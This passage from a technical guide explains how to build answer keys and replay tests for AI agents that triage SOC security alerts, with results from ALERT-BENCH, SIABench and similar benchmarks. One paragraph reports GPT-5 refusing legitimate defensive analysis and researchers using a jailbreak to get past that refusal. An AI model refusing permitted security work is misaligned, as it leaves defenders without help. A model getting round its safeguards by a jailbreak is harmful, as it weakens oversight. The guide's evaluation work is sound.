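Confirmed incidents avoid this artificiality, but the evidence about them is late and incomplete. Yang and colleagues collected the centre's reports on 227 successful attacks over 20 years. The reports recorded how the attacker broke in for 78% of the attacks, an attacker's address for 67% and a start time for only 54%. Among 28 attacks since 2016 with usable dates, investigations took 53 days on average and 253 days at most. An answer key for recent alerts may therefore need correcting several months later.

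Linking an incident to its alerts introduces more errors. Yang and colleagues matched alerts to attacks by address and day. For one stolen account, this produced two alerts that were unrelated to the attack, and for two other attacks the alert records were missing. Anyone planning to use incidents as ground truth should save the surrounding records early. The Illinois centre, for example, kept its network connection logs for only two years because of their size.

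Undiscovered attacks are a bigger problem. If the agent closes an alert about a real attack, the attack may never be reported as an incident, so a miss rate based on confirmed incidents will usually be too low, perhaps by a lot.

### Old tickets and the 3CX case

Past tickets are plentiful, and most of their verdicts are probably right, but an analyst's verdict also depends on the pressures of the job. Alahmadi and colleagues interviewed 21 practitioners in seven SOCs. Some SOCs judge their analysts by how many tickets they close, which encourages quick closures. Analysts at companies that monitor other firms' networks said they passed on anything doubtful, because missing something could make them look incompetent or lead to fines. The same alert might get different verdicts in the two kinds of SOC.

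Analysts can also lack the context they need to judge an alert. One interviewee's team spent time on a flood of unusual network messages before learning that somebody had installed a new security tool without telling them. Another said that security classification prevented some analysts from seeing diagrams of the networks they monitored. The final entry in a ticket may also not be the analyst's judgement. If a customer replies that it already knows about the activity, the alert may be recorded as a false positive, although the rule worked and nobody has established that the activity was safe.

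Alahmadi and colleagues also describe the 2013 theft of card data from the American retailer Target. A newly installed product detected the attackers' malware, and Target's SOC in Bangalore passed the alarm to the SOC in Minneapolis, which took no action.

In the 3CX case of March 2023, the mistaken view was more widely shared than at Target, where one team failed to act. Attackers had inserted malicious code into the desktop app of 3CX, which supplies phone systems to businesses. SentinelOne's products began flagging the app on 22 March. It was a genuine update from a known supplier with a valid digital signature, and customers asked on 3CX's forum whether the detections were false alarms. 3CX's support staff suggested that they raise the matter with SentinelOne. On 29 March, CrowdStrike publicly reported malicious activity from the app, and 3CX confirmed the compromise the next day.

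An analyst who closed one of those alerts on 24 March would have been one of many. If the SOC had then tested an AI agent against that week's tickets, the agent would have earned a point for repeating the mistake. Vuksan (2026), in *Faster Isn't the Same as Right*, uses the breach to argue that fast AI verdicts need stronger evidence. The human verdicts in the answer key need it too. The tester should date each label and be ready to change it and recalculate the score.

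### Why two labels may be too few

Recorded data sets usually label each alert as either an attack or harmless, but real alerts fit these two labels poorly. Yang and colleagues distinguish successful attacks, failed attempts and benign triggers. One company in Alahmadi's study sold furniture called a drop table. "Drop table" is also a database command that attackers use to destroy data, so every sale triggered an alert for a database attack. That alert and one for a failed password-guessing attempt may both be closed, but only the password guessing involves an attacker.

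The distinction affects what a miss rate means. Of the 225 attack alerts in the test by Tsegai and colleagues, 126 came from a scan for hidden web pages, 94 from a scan of the WordPress site, 3 from another scan and 2 from the attacker taking administrator rights. In AIT's script, the scan for hidden pages finds nothing that helps the attacker, so more than half the "attack" alerts come from a step that failed. Closing them would still be unsafe, because this attacker was already inside the company's network on stolen credentials. The same scan from a random internet address would deserve much less attention.

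Failed attempts can also be early warnings. About a month before the database break-in at the Illinois centre, the attacker's address scanned the centre's machines, including the one later compromised, on five days. The scans raised five alerts. Closing them may have been right at the time, given how many scans the centre receives, but labelling them "harmless" would be wrong.

A tester also cannot infer an alert's label from what the defences did, because they may block benign activity. The Illinois centre's automatic blocking system handled 44.9% of alerts in the later part of the study, and Yang and colleagues found that nearly two-fifths of these were benign triggers.

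A workable answer key has four substantive labels: successful attack, failed attempt, benign trigger, and rule error (the suspicious activity never took place). Before looking at results, the SOC decides which of these the agent should escalate. It can then report more than one miss rate. Suppose a test contains 4 alerts from successful attacks and 36 from failed attempts, and the agent closes 1 of the 4 and 30 of the 36. Its miss rate is 25% for successful attacks and 78% for both kinds together. A SOC that wants to see every attempt would reject this agent, but one that ignores routine scans would care mainly about the 25% and would want a test with more than four alerts from successful attacks.

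### Counting alerts or intrusions

The tester needs to count misses by intrusion as well as by alert, because closing one of an intrusion's fifty alerts is far less serious than closing all fifty. The count by alert should also show each attack step separately, because a single step can produce nearly all the alerts. In the sample output that AIT publishes for one of its eight runs, about 420,000 alerts remain after filtering. The scan for hidden pages accounts for 410,333 of these, and the steps from the web shell onwards, when the attacker takes over the server, account for 23. An agent that closed only those 23 would miss the entire takeover, yet its overall miss rate would be about 0.005%.

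A tester who counts by intrusion has to define when the agent has caught one. "At least one escalated alert" is a sensible starting definition, but it needs a deadline. In the Illinois database case, the first alert came at 3:44 a.m., minutes after the break-in, and an analyst cut the machine off at 7:11. An agent that escalated only the last alert in that period would have met the definition without saving any time. The tester could require an escalation within an hour of the first alert, or before the intruder takes a particular step, such as stealing data.

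The tester also has to decide which alerts belong together. The tester can read this from the attacker's log if the attack was seeded or recorded, but somebody has to infer it for real alerts. *A Graph-Based Approach to Alert Contextualisation in Security Operations Centres* (2025) groups alerts that share a user name or an IP address within a time limit that varies with the type of attack step. Too long a limit merges two intrusions into one, so a single escalation counts as catching both, while too short a limit splits one intrusion into several.

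An agent's results on alerts from one intrusion are also weak evidence of how it would handle a different intruder. An agent that understands one attacker's scans may get a hundred alerts right for that same reason. The *AIT Alert Data Set* contains about 2.66 million alerts, but they come from eight repetitions of the same attack plan. All 225 attack alerts in Tsegai's test come from one of those repetitions.

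### A protocol for expert review

For real alerts with no attacker's log, fresh review is usually the best source available, but it takes a lot of time. At Elastic's figure of 30 minutes per alert, two experts who each judge the same 200 alerts would need 200 hours in total. The following procedure makes good use of that time.

1. **Preparing the alerts.** Someone outside the review removes the agent's verdict, its written reason, the alert's status and any earlier analyst's verdict. The set should mix alerts that the agent closed with alerts that it escalated. If reviewers know that every alert in front of them is a closed one, they know the agent's verdict without seeing it.
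2. **Supplying the evidence.** Reviewers get the surrounding records and may run their own searches. They also get anything learned since, such as a supplier's later warning, because the aim is to establish what happened. They note separately whether the records available when the agent decided would have been enough.
3. **Judging separately.** Two experts, neither of whom handled the original alert or works for the seller, each choose a label and list the records that support it before seeing the other's answer. The reasons matter because, in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, analysts seldom gave a correct justification even though most of their decisions were right.
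4. **Settling disputes.** A third expert rules on every disagreement, also without seeing the agent's verdict. This expert should judge a random selection of the agreed alerts too, since two people can make the same mistake.
5. **Allowing "undecidable".** Reviewers use this label when the records are missing or support more than one explanation. Yang and colleagues left about 24% of their alerts unexplained, so a review that settles every alert has probably forced some answers.

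The tester should report undecidable alerts and show how much they could change the result. Suppose reviewers identify 20 alerts as attacks, and the agent closed 2 of them. The reviewers can't decide on another 10, of which the agent closed 8 and escalated 2. If the 8 were harmless and the 2 were attacks, the agent missed 2 of 22 attacks, a miss rate of 9%. If the 8 were attacks and the 2 were harmless, it missed 10 of 28, or 36%. When the range is that wide, finding better records for the 10 undecidable alerts will help more than reviewing 100 more alerts.

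### Checking whether the experts really agree

Before using the experts' labels, the tester needs to know whether both experts applied the same standard. The share of alerts they agreed on is a poor measure of this when attacks are rare. In this invented example, which omits undecidable alerts for simplicity, two experts each review the same 1,000 alerts.

| | Second expert: attack | Second expert: harmless | Total |
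|---|---|---|---|
| First expert: attack | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| First expert: harmless | 15 | 965 | 980 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The experts agree on 970 alerts, or 97%. But of the 35 alerts that at least one of them calls an attack, they agree on only 5. They agree mostly because each calls nearly everything harmless.

Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement with the agreement that two people would reach by chance if each kept to their own proportions of "attack" and "harmless" but assigned the labels at random:

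kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Each expert labels 2% of alerts as attacks. By chance, both would say "attack" for 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.04% of alerts and "harmless" for 0.98 × 0.98 = 96.04%, so they would agree by chance on 96.08%. They actually agree on 97%, so kappa is (0.97 − 0.9608) / (1 − 0.9608), or about 0.23. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

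If the experts had instead agreed on 15 attacks and each had marked 5 more that the other did not, raw agreement would have risen only from 97% to 99%, but kappa would have risen to 0.74. A second expert who called all 1,000 alerts harmless without examining them would agree with the first on 98% of them, more than the 97% in the table, but kappa would be 0.

If kappa is low, the tester should stop and read the disputed alerts with both experts. Often the problem is in the definitions. For instance, one expert may count failed attempts as attacks while the other doesn't. With so few attacks, a handful of changed labels can change kappa a lot, so the tester should publish the whole table with it. Kappa also depends on how common attacks are in the set, so a figure from a review with extra suspicious alerts mixed in won't apply to the SOC's ordinary stream. A high kappa doesn't show that the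 experts are right, since two experts who both took the 3CX detections for false alarms would have agreed perfectly.

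## Building a replay test

Once the tester has an answer key, they can replay those alerts to the agent and count its errors. In a replay, the tester feeds recorded telemetry to a separate test system so that the agent investigates past alerts as if they were new. The tester chooses a period, preserves its telemetry, runs the telemetry through a SIEM to raise alerts, and attaches labels that the agent cannot see. The agent then receives one alert at a time, with a fixed set of search tools. The test software records every query, result and verdict, and the tester scores them only after the last investigation has ended.

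Tsegai and colleagues built their test, ALERT-BENCH, this way from one of AIT's recordings. A SOC can follow the same steps with its own telemetry, but real telemetry raises problems that a recording of an invented company does not.

### Choosing and preserving a period

The period must be old enough that investigators have found the attacks in it and recent enough that its logs still exist. Investigations at the Illinois centre took 53 days on average, so a SOC that deletes detailed logs after 90 days has little time to run the test. It can copy its telemetry now and run the test a few months later.

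The copy has to start well before the first alert in the test, because agents use earlier records to investigate. Elastic's agents read cases closed in the previous 30 days, so a test on alerts from March would need closed cases from late January onwards. Without this earlier data, ordinary activity at the start of March would look new, because the agent could find no earlier examples of it. ALERT-BENCH covers only four days, so an agent investigating an alert from the first morning has very little history to search.

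Tsegai and colleagues picked the AIT run with the fewest alerts, which made it practical to test several agent designs, and their choice did not depend on any agent's results. A SOC should also choose which period to replay before it sees any scores. Otherwise, the tester can pick the month that gives the result they prefer, just as a seller can when deciding which of five tests to publish.

The tester needs the raw telemetry as well as the old alerts, since the agent may search for any record, and this can take up a lot of space. The logs in *ExCyTIn-Bench* (Wu, Velazco and colleagues, 2025) cover 44 days of activity at a fictional company that Microsoft uses for product demonstrations, and they came to 14.3 million rows and 18 gigabytes.

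Each record should keep its original time and host name. A login may be suspicious at 3 a.m. but not at 3 p.m., and the agent uses host names to connect records. Some systems stamp records with the time of import, which would make a month of activity appear to have happened in one afternoon. ALERT-BENCH keeps the original times and names.

If outsiders will run the test, the SOC may have to disguise personal data first. Wu and colleagues used a language model to flag columns that might contain such data, and experts reviewed the list. Software then replaced each name or address with an invented one in the same format, using the same replacement each time the original appeared, so an agent can still follow one person from the login records to the email records. Internet addresses made up about 95% of the distinct values that needed replacing.

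But random replacements can remove evidence. An internal address may be replaced with one that looks external, and two machines on the same office network may appear to be on different ones. The tester can limit this by replacing internal addresses with other internal ones and keeping machines that share a network on the same network after replacement.

### Raising the alerts and hiding the labels

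The tester loads the telemetry into a test copy of the SIEM in time order, because some rules count events. For example, one Wazuh rule in ALERT-BENCH fires on repeated 400 errors from the same source. If the records arrived out of order, it could fire at the wrong time or not at all. Tsegai and colleagues also loaded alerts that Suricata, a tool that monitors network traffic for attacks, had already raised.

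To reproduce its old alerts, a SOC should use the detection rules that were in force at the time, then compare the new alerts with the original list. If some are missing, the SOC may have failed to copy a log, and it is better to learn this before the agent searches for the same records.

The test system also produces activity of its own, so Tsegai and colleagues removed alerts that came from unrelated activity on the machine running the SIEM. They identified these alerts by source and host, without using the labels, so the filter could not favour either kind of alert. They then assigned labels by matching events to AIT's annotations, as described earlier, and stored the labels outside the system that the agents could search.

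They drew a fixed sample of 1,247 from the labelled alerts. They sampled attack alerts by attack step and harmless alerts by detection rule, to keep every attack step and stay close to the recording's mix of alerts. Attacks make up 18% of the sample, a far larger share than in most SOCs' ordinary alerts, and this affects which results carry over. Suppose an agent closes 10% of attack alerts and escalates 5% of harmless ones.

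| Share of attacks among alerts | Miss rate | Investigation load | Closure reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18%, as in ALERT-BENCH | 10% | 20.3% | 97.7% |
| 0.2%, as in the earlier examples | 10% | 5.2% | 99.98% |

The agent behaves identically in both rows. A tester who adds attacks to a replay can report the miss rate as measured but has to recalculate the other two figures for the SOC's usual mix of alerts.

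### Running and recording the investigations

Each ALERT-BENCH investigation starts from a single alert. The agent can use the four search operations described earlier, which list related alerts, follow an address or user name, count alerts and look for unusual patterns. A separate lookup maps each of the SIEM's identifiers to a machine. Every agent design gets the same tools and tool descriptions, so differences in the results come from how each design investigates.

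A commercial agent comes with its own search tools, which the tester has to connect to the test SIEM. The tester also has to check how these tools interpret relative times. If the agent searches "the last 24 hours" and the software counts back from today, a search about an alert from March will find nothing. ALERT-BENCH avoids this by counting back from the time of the alert.

The tester should also allow the agent as many searches as it gets in live use. When Wu and colleagues raised the limit from 5 steps to 25, the average score of one model, o4-mini, rose from about 0.07 to 0.37 out of 1. A lower limit than in live use could make a good agent score poorly, and a higher one could inflate the score of a product whose seller restricts searches to save money.

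During each investigation, ALERT-BENCH records the queries in order, with their exact terms and results, along with any intermediate decisions and the final decision. It also records the time taken and the amount of text the model processed. It stores the error message if the SIEM rejects a query, and an empty result if a query matches no records.

These two outcomes need separate records because they call for different repairs. Suppose an agent closes an alert after finding no suspicious logins. If the search ran properly, the agent may have looked in the wrong place or for the wrong person. If the search failed because the agent misspelled a field name, the agent never checked the logins. Tsegai and colleagues checked their reading of the records by writing two separate programs to extract the search outcomes. Both programs gave the same results for all 6,235 investigations.

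Some investigations end without a verdict. A model may run out of steps, or refuse because material about an attack looks like a request for help with one. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) reports such refusals from GPT-5. The researchers used a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round a model's restrictions, so that GPT-5 would finish every task. This made sense because they were measuring the model's skill. A SOC testing a product should leave the prompt unchanged and count the refusals, because the product would refuse in live use too.

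The scoring rules that the tester fixes in advance should cover refusals and which verdict counts if the agent revises its first one. Elastic's agents reinvestigate whenever a new alert joins a case and may replace their summary until an analyst takes it over, so the first and last verdicts could differ.

Waiting until the end to score also prevents tuning on the test. If the tester sees that the agent missed six attacks, adjusts the prompt and runs the same alerts again, any improvement may apply only to those six. Tsegai and colleagues set aside 170 other alerts for developing their own agent, AIDA, and fixed its prompts before running the main test. These alerts came from the same recording as the test alerts, so the team still had some familiarity with the attack.

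### Tests that leave out part of the job

Several published tests have similar aims but skip some of these steps. SIABench, the test by Jajodia and colleagues, does require a verdict on each of its 135 alerts. The model receives an alert with a recording of about 10,000 network packets, which it can examine with any tools, and must classify the alert as a true or false positive.

The researchers have already chosen the recording, though, which is a large part of the work. They also separated harmless traffic from attack traffic before cutting it into pieces, so the model rarely has to find a few suspicious packets in a busy day's traffic. GPT-5 judged 98 of the 100 alerts from one source correctly, which shows that it can interpret well-chosen evidence, but the test didn't measure whether it would have found that evidence in a SIEM.

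ExCyTIn-Bench has the opposite gap. Wu and colleagues give the agent 57 tables of logs and let it write its own database queries, without telling it how the tables are organised. Each question starts from one alert in a simulated attack and asks for a detail connected to another, such as the account the attacker used. The agent earns partial credit for finding some of the intermediate steps.

This tests how thoroughly an agent searches, but every question is about an attack, so the agent knows there is something to find and never has to decide whether an alert is harmless. The best model in the study averaged 0.606 out of 1, which cannot be converted into a miss rate.

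In one side experiment, GPT-4o's average score was 0.260 when the database held both raw logs and security alerts. It fell to 0.213 without the alert tables and rose to 0.459 with only those tables. The questions came from the alert tables, which partly explains the result, and the raw logs added irrelevant material. A tester can change an agent's score considerably by choosing which tables to load. The fairest choice is to load everything the agent would have in live use, including the irrelevant parts.

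*CyberSOCEval* (Deason, Bali and colleagues, 2025) tests knowledge and reasoning that an analyst might need. Researchers from Meta and CrowdStrike ran malicious files in a sandbox, an isolated computer that records what a program does, and wrote 609 multiple-choice questions about the resulting reports. A second set of questions covers published reports on attackers. Models answered between 23% and 34% of the malware questions correctly, and an answer counted only if the model selected every correct option and no others.

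These questions are hard, and a model that cannot follow a sandbox report would probably struggle with some alerts. Deason and colleagues believe that success on the questions should carry over to other kinds of log, but their experiments do not test this. In the benchmark, the model has no alert to close and no evidence to look for, and every file in the malware set is malicious. A SOC could use the scores to shortlist models, but it would still need a replay to learn how many alerts about real attacks an agent built on one of those models closes.

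### How the answers can leak

Even when the labels are hidden, an agent may be able to learn the answer from other sources, such as threat intelligence (published information about attackers' addresses, files and methods). Suppose a SOC replays one of the 3CX alerts from 24 March 2023, five days before the public warning. An agent that looks up the file today will find that it was malicious. The agent will get the alert right, but the test won't show how the agent would have decided on 24 March.

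The tester can fix this by cutting off live internet access and supplying the intelligence that was available at the time. This is easiest if the SOC routinely saves the results of its look-ups. Filtering a current database by publication date is a weaker substitute, because its owners may have edited old entries. If no dated copy exists, the tester can switch the look-up off and report that the agent worked without it.

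The model may also have learned about the event in training. Any model trained on news from April 2023 could recognise the 3CX case without looking anything up. For famous attacks, the only reliable fix is to use alerts from after the model's training cut-off, the date its training data ends.

Later telemetry can also reveal the answer. A live agent that decides within a minute of an alert cannot see what the intruder does an hour later, but a test SIEM holding the whole month's records can return that activity. Tsegai and colleagues tie searches to the alert's time but do not describe a cut-off after it, so their agents may have seen more than a live agent would. A tester can prevent this by having the search tools return only records that would have reached the SIEM by the time the agent normally decides.

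Public data sets create a further risk, because a model may have been trained on both the logs and the labels. AIT published its recordings in 2022, and Tsegai and colleagues do not report checking whether GPT-4.1, their main model, had been trained on them. The first five agent designs they tested each missed at least 40% of attack alerts, so the model had not memorised all the labels, but it could still have had some advantage. Wu and colleagues considered leakage unlikely because their data was new, but models released since then may have been trained on it.

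For the 25 longer incident exercises in SIABench, which also come from public sources, Jajodia and colleagues reworded the descriptions, removed company names and gave files neutral names. They then tested two of the models on seven exercises published after those models' training cut-offs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 60%, compared with 71% on the original exercises, and GPT-4o scored 37%, compared with 58%.

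Jajodia and colleagues conclude from Claude's continued lead that leakage had little influence. But Claude could also have stayed ahead if both models had remembered some of the older answers. The lower scores on the newer exercises do not prove leakage either, because those exercises may have been harder. A clearer check would be to run the same alerts twice, once as published and once with names, addresses and dates consistently changed. The difficulty would stay nearly the same, so a large drop in score on the changed version would suggest that the model had remembered the published one.

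The safest material is telemetry that has never been public. A SOC's own logs usually qualify, unless the seller has used them to train or adjust its product. Rerunning AIT's attack scripts with different details would also help, although a model could still recognise the general plan of the attack.

Past tickets are the easiest source of leaked answers to overlook. Elastic's agents look up closed cases from the same detection rule and are instructed to treat the analyst's closing reason and summary as the truth. This is sensible in live use, where the current alert has no closing reason yet. In a replay, the case database may already contain the ticket for the alert being tested. The agent could then read that an analyst closed the alert as harmless, repeat that verdict and be marked correct.

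Removing that one ticket may not be enough. If an intruder set off ten alerts and analysts handled them in three cases, the other two cases could also reveal the answer. The tester should restore the case database as it stood when the alert fired, without later cases, notes or corrections. Earlier cases should stay, mistakes included, because the live agent would have read them. Elastic's written guides for each detection rule should also be restored to their versions at that time, since an engineer may have added advice after the attack used in the test.

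Some products, such as Stellar Cyber's, also learn from analysts' corrections. If the SOC was already using the product during the test period, it needs a fresh copy or one restored to its state before the period began.

### Repeating runs and fixing versions

A language model may answer differently each time it receives the same alert. Part of the variation comes from temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness the model uses in choosing words, but some remains even at zero. Jajodia and colleagues set the temperature to zero, fixed the random seed and ran each task three times with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The results still varied, especially for GPT-4o on the harder tasks. The models did not always use the same commands, and one wrong command early on could change everything that followed.

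Tsegai and colleagues ran their first five agent designs once on each alert. They set the temperature at 0.2 for four designs and at 0.7 for the fifth, which takes a majority vote of three varied investigations. Their totals therefore contain some chance variation that they did not measure.

Suppose a tester runs an agent five times on 20 attack alerts, with these results.

| Number of attack alerts | Times the agent closed each one | Total closures |
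|---|---|---|
| 17 | 0 of 5 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 of 5 | 10 |
| 1 | 2 of 5 | 2 |
| 20 in all | | 12 of 100 verdicts |

The average miss rate is 12%. A single run would have given either 10% or 15%, depending on whether the agent escalated the last alert. The average is a better estimate of what the SOC would get than a majority vote, because in live operation the agent decides only once. A majority vote would count the last alert as caught, since the agent escalated it in three of the five runs, but that result would describe a different product, one that investigates every alert five times and costs about five times as much to run.

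The last alert is also the best one to study, because the tester can compare the two investigations that ended in closure with the three that ended in escalation and may find where they diverged. Perhaps the agent searched a whole day in three runs and only ten minutes in the other two. The seller could fix that by requiring the longer search.

Five runs are too few to estimate how often the agent would close this alert. Two closures in five runs give a 95% confidence interval of about 5% to 85% for the true rate. Five runs can also miss a rarer problem. If the agent closes an alert one time in ten, there is a 59% chance that it will escalate the alert in all five runs.

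Repeats cannot make up for a shortage of attacks either. The 100 verdicts in the table cover only 20 alerts, and rerunning those alerts would not show how the agent handles a different one. A tester who can afford only 100 investigations will usually learn more from 100 different attack alerts than from running 20 alerts five times each. In practice, though, labelled attacks are scarce and runs are cheap. AIDA cost about 11 cents per alert, so five runs on all 1,247 alerts would cost roughly $680.

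Repeated runs are comparable only if the agent stays the same. Tsegai and colleagues name the exact version of their main model, gpt-4.1-2025-04-14, because a provider can change what a general name such as "GPT-4.1" refers to. The prompt and tools must also stay the same. Elastic rose from 60% to 92% without changing the model, so a record of the model alone would not explain the rise. The tester should save the model version and settings, the full prompts, the tool descriptions, the detection rules and the product's version number.

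A seller that hosts its own agent may not reveal all this, and may update the agent during the test. The tester can run a small group of alerts several times at the start and again at the end. If the start and end results differ by more than the usual variation between runs, something has probably changed.

A model version may become unavailable even if the SOC carefully recorded which one it tested. Jajodia and colleagues could not try Claude 3.5 Sonnet on their newest exercises because it had been withdrawn. Someone could still check the old scores using the saved transcripts, but the SOC would have to repeat the replay with the replacement model before relying on it.

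### What a replay cannot reproduce

Some evidence will no longer exist when the replay runs. An agent in live use might query a computer for its running programs, but a replay can return that list only if somebody saved it at the time. The SOC may also have deleted some logs before making its copy. In both cases, the test system should return a message that the source is unavailable, because an empty result would wrongly suggest that nothing happened. If the agent escalates because evidence is missing, its investigation load will look higher than it would in live use.

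An agent may also need to ask a person. Elastic's investigation reports include a field for the person who can confirm the activity. If an employee signs in from an unfamiliar country, the quickest check is to ask whether they are travelling. A replay can use the employee's real reply if the original analyst asked the same question and kept the answer. Without that answer, a tester who invents a reply may decide the case for the agent. It is safer to record the investigation as unfinished and report the number of unfinished investigations.

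Telemetry omits much of what an organisation's staff know about it. Tsegai and colleagues list account roles, the purpose of each machine, approved maintenance and records of planned changes as information that ALERT-BENCH lacks. A SOC can add some of this from its own files, but it must use the information as it stood at the time of each alert. For example, Elastic's agents check whether a user is due to leave within 90 days. In a replay of an alert from March, a current staff list would show that the user left in April, even if nobody knew in March that this would happen. Some information was never written down, such as the existence of the scanner at the Illinois centre. An agent tested without such information may escalate alerts that it would have closed correctly with a colleague's help.

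Finally, the recorded events do not change in response to the agent's actions. If the agent locks a stolen account during a replay, the intruder in the logs keeps using it. A real intruder might have left, or switched to another account and set off different alerts. The original SOC's actions are also fixed in the recording. In the Illinois database case, an analyst cut off the compromised machine. If an agent closes those alerts in a replay, the test can count a miss, but it cannot measure the damage that would have followed if the machine had stayed connected.

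An agent's closures can also affect how it handles later alerts. In live use, an agent that reads past cases may find its own earlier mistakes, whereas a replay normally supplies the case history that human analysts left. The tester can partly correct for this by running the alerts in order and adding each of the agent's closures to the history before the next alert. This shows whether one mistake leads to more, but it also makes the score depend on the order of the alerts, so the tester has to repeat the whole sequence to measure the variation.

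## What replay tests have found

In the replay test by Tsegai and colleagues, each of five common agent designs closed at least 40% of the attack alerts. When Jajodia and colleagues gave language models the evidence along with the alert, the best two models closed at most 4% of the attack alerts in their larger set. The two tests differ in several other ways, including the models and the kinds of attack. Finding out which differences matter is the best available way to learn when to trust an agent's closures.

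### Five ways to run an investigation

All five designs in ALERT-BENCH used the same search tools and the same model (GPT-4.1, from April 2025), but they organised the work differently.

- Direct-Prompt makes up to three searches and then decides.
- ReAct makes up to five and uses each result to choose the next search.
- Self-Consistency runs three separate ReAct investigations and takes a majority vote.
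- Self-Refine investigates, then criticises and revises its own decision, with up to seven searches in all.
- Chain-of-Verification investigates, writes itself questions to check its decision, answers them and revises, with up to ten searches.

Of the 1,247 alerts, 225 came from an attack and 1,022 were harmless. Several counts in the table are calculated from the scores Tsegai and colleagues published.

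| Design | Attack alerts closed | Miss rate | Harmless alerts escalated | Investigation load | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | 91 | 40.4% | 1 | 10.8% | 92.6% |
| Self-Refine | 115 | 51.1% | 65 | 14.0% | 85.6% |
| ReAct | 116 | 51.6% | 15 | 9.9% | 89.5% |
| Self-Consistency | 122 | 54.2% | 3 | 8.5% | 90.0% |
| Chain-of-Verification | 158 | 70.2% | 69 | 10.9% | 81.8% |
| Closing every alert | 225 | 100% | 0 | 0% | 82.0% |

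Direct-Prompt reached 92.6% accuracy even though it closed two in every five attack alerts. Chain-of-Verification made 1,020 correct decisions, two fewer than an agent that closed every alert would have made.

Direct-Prompt, the cheapest design, did best. It cost about 1.6 cents per alert, compared with about 10.7 cents for Chain-of-Verification. Self-Consistency processed more than five times as much text as Direct-Prompt and missed 31 more attack alerts. The more expensive designs used their extra computing to repeat investigations or reconsider decisions. Neither helped here, although extra computing is not harmful in itself.

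With 225 attack alerts, the 95% confidence interval for Direct-Prompt's miss rate runs from about 34% to 47%. The true uncertainty is greater, because the interval is calculated as if the alerts were independent, but nearly all of them came from two scans by one attacker. Direct-Prompt made more correct decisions than each of the other four designs, by more than chance in the selection of alerts could explain. The ranking of the other four is less certain.

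### When a search finds nothing

Tsegai and colleagues also examined the logs of all 6,235 investigations to see what the agents had found before deciding. When none of ReAct's searches returned a record, it closed 98.6% of attack alerts (69 of 70). When at least one search returned a record, it closed 30.3% (47 of 155). Direct-Prompt closed 80.0% and 27.6%, respectively, and Self-Refine closed 96.2% and 37.6%.

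An empty result shows only that no record matched that search. In a later run on another AIT recording, an agent investigated an alert from a scan for hidden web pages by searching for the page address in the alert. The attacker's software had requested that address only once, so the search returned only the original alert, and the agent closed the alert. A search for the scanner's IP address would presumably have found the rest of the scan.

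Each additional empty search result made closing the alert more likely. ReAct escalated 86.5% of attack alerts when none of its searches came back empty, but only 11.9% when two did.

These figures show an association, which may arise partly because alerts with few related records are harder to judge. But a comparison of ReAct with Direct-Prompt suggests that empty searches also have an effect of their own. Each closed 47 attack alerts after finding at least one record, so the whole difference between their totals comes from alerts closed after finding nothing, which numbered 69 for ReAct and 44 for Direct-Prompt. A tester could check the cause directly by rerunning attack alerts that an agent had escalated, making every search return nothing, and counting how many verdicts changed.

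The problem is hard to see in overall accuracy because closing an alert after an empty search is usually correct. Across the five designs, agents that found nothing closed 937 harmless alerts and missed 211 attacks, so about 82% of these closures were correct. But 82% of all alerts in the sample were harmless, so closing alerts at random would have been just as accurate. When agents closed an alert after finding at least one record, they were right about 91% of the time.

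The problem would be even harder to see in most SOCs. Suppose an agent behaved like the average of the five designs on 10,000 alerts, 20 of them from attacks. It would close about 1,830 harmless alerts and about four attack alerts after finding nothing. A reviewer who checked 100 of these closures would have roughly a four-in-five chance of finding no mistake, even though the agent had missed a fifth of the attack alerts this way.

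The SOC could have the software escalate every alert whose searches all came back empty. In this example, that would catch the four attack alerts but also send analysts about 1,830 harmless ones, which would take about 915 hours to review at 30 minutes each. Requiring the agent to try a broader search before closing such an alert would take far less time, but the SOC would need a replay to test whether it worked.

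### No extra effort before closing

An agent has more reason to search thoroughly before closing an alert than before escalating it, because an analyst will check an escalation. But the five designs did not consistently search more before closing. Their average number of searches before closing ranged from 0.86 to 1.25 times the number before escalating.

Four designs also averaged fewer successful searches before closing an alert than before escalating one. ReAct averaged 0.92 before closing and 1.24 before escalating, and Chain-of-Verification averaged 1.68 and 2.55. Only Direct-Prompt showed no difference. Some of this gap may reflect the alerts themselves, because a scan leaves many related records that a search can find. The number of searches attempted is better evidence of effort, and it was only slightly higher before closing.

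None of the five designs required a fuller investigation before closure, so this is how the agents behaved by default. A SOC can make the same comparison with its own product if the logs list every search. If the product searches no more thoroughly before closing an alert than before escalating one, its closures deserve closer review, though it isn't necessarily missing attacks.

### High scores with the evidence supplied

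In SIABench, Jajodia and colleagues supply the relevant network recording with each alert. In the table, a verdict of "true positive" counts as an escalation and "false positive" counts as a closure.

| Model | Larger set: attack alerts closed (of 50) | Larger set: harmless alerts escalated (of 50) | Smaller set: attack alerts closed (of 5) | Smaller set: harmless alerts escalated (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
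| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 3 | 8 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7 | 18 | 1 | 16 |

On the smaller set, each model missed one of the five attack alerts. That is a miss rate of 20%, but with so few alerts the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 62%.

The larger set gives a better estimate of misses but a poor estimate of workload, because it has only 50 harmless alerts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 escalated 8% of them, which would mean about 800 needless investigations in a SOC with 9,980 harmless alerts. GPT-5 escalated none, but that result is still consistent with a true rate of up to 7%, or about 700 needless investigations.

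In SIABench's 25 longer exercises, a model answers a series of questions about an attack. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 each averaged more than 80% correct per exercise, but Claude answered every question correctly in only eight exercises and GPT-5 in only five. Jajodia and colleagues found that one early failure often led to wrong answers later. For example, a model that never extracted a malicious file from the network recording could not answer questions about the file. An agent searching a SIEM faces the same risk, because it may need one record to know where to look for the next.

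### What might explain the gap

The most likely explanation is that SIABench supplies the evidence, since models much weaker than GPT-5 could recognise attacks there. GPT-4o, which is older than GPT-4.1, answered 11 of 12 questions about scanning and other attack preparations, although the questions told it what to look for. GPT-4o-mini closed only 14% of attack alerts in the larger set, partly because it tended to call alerts attacks.

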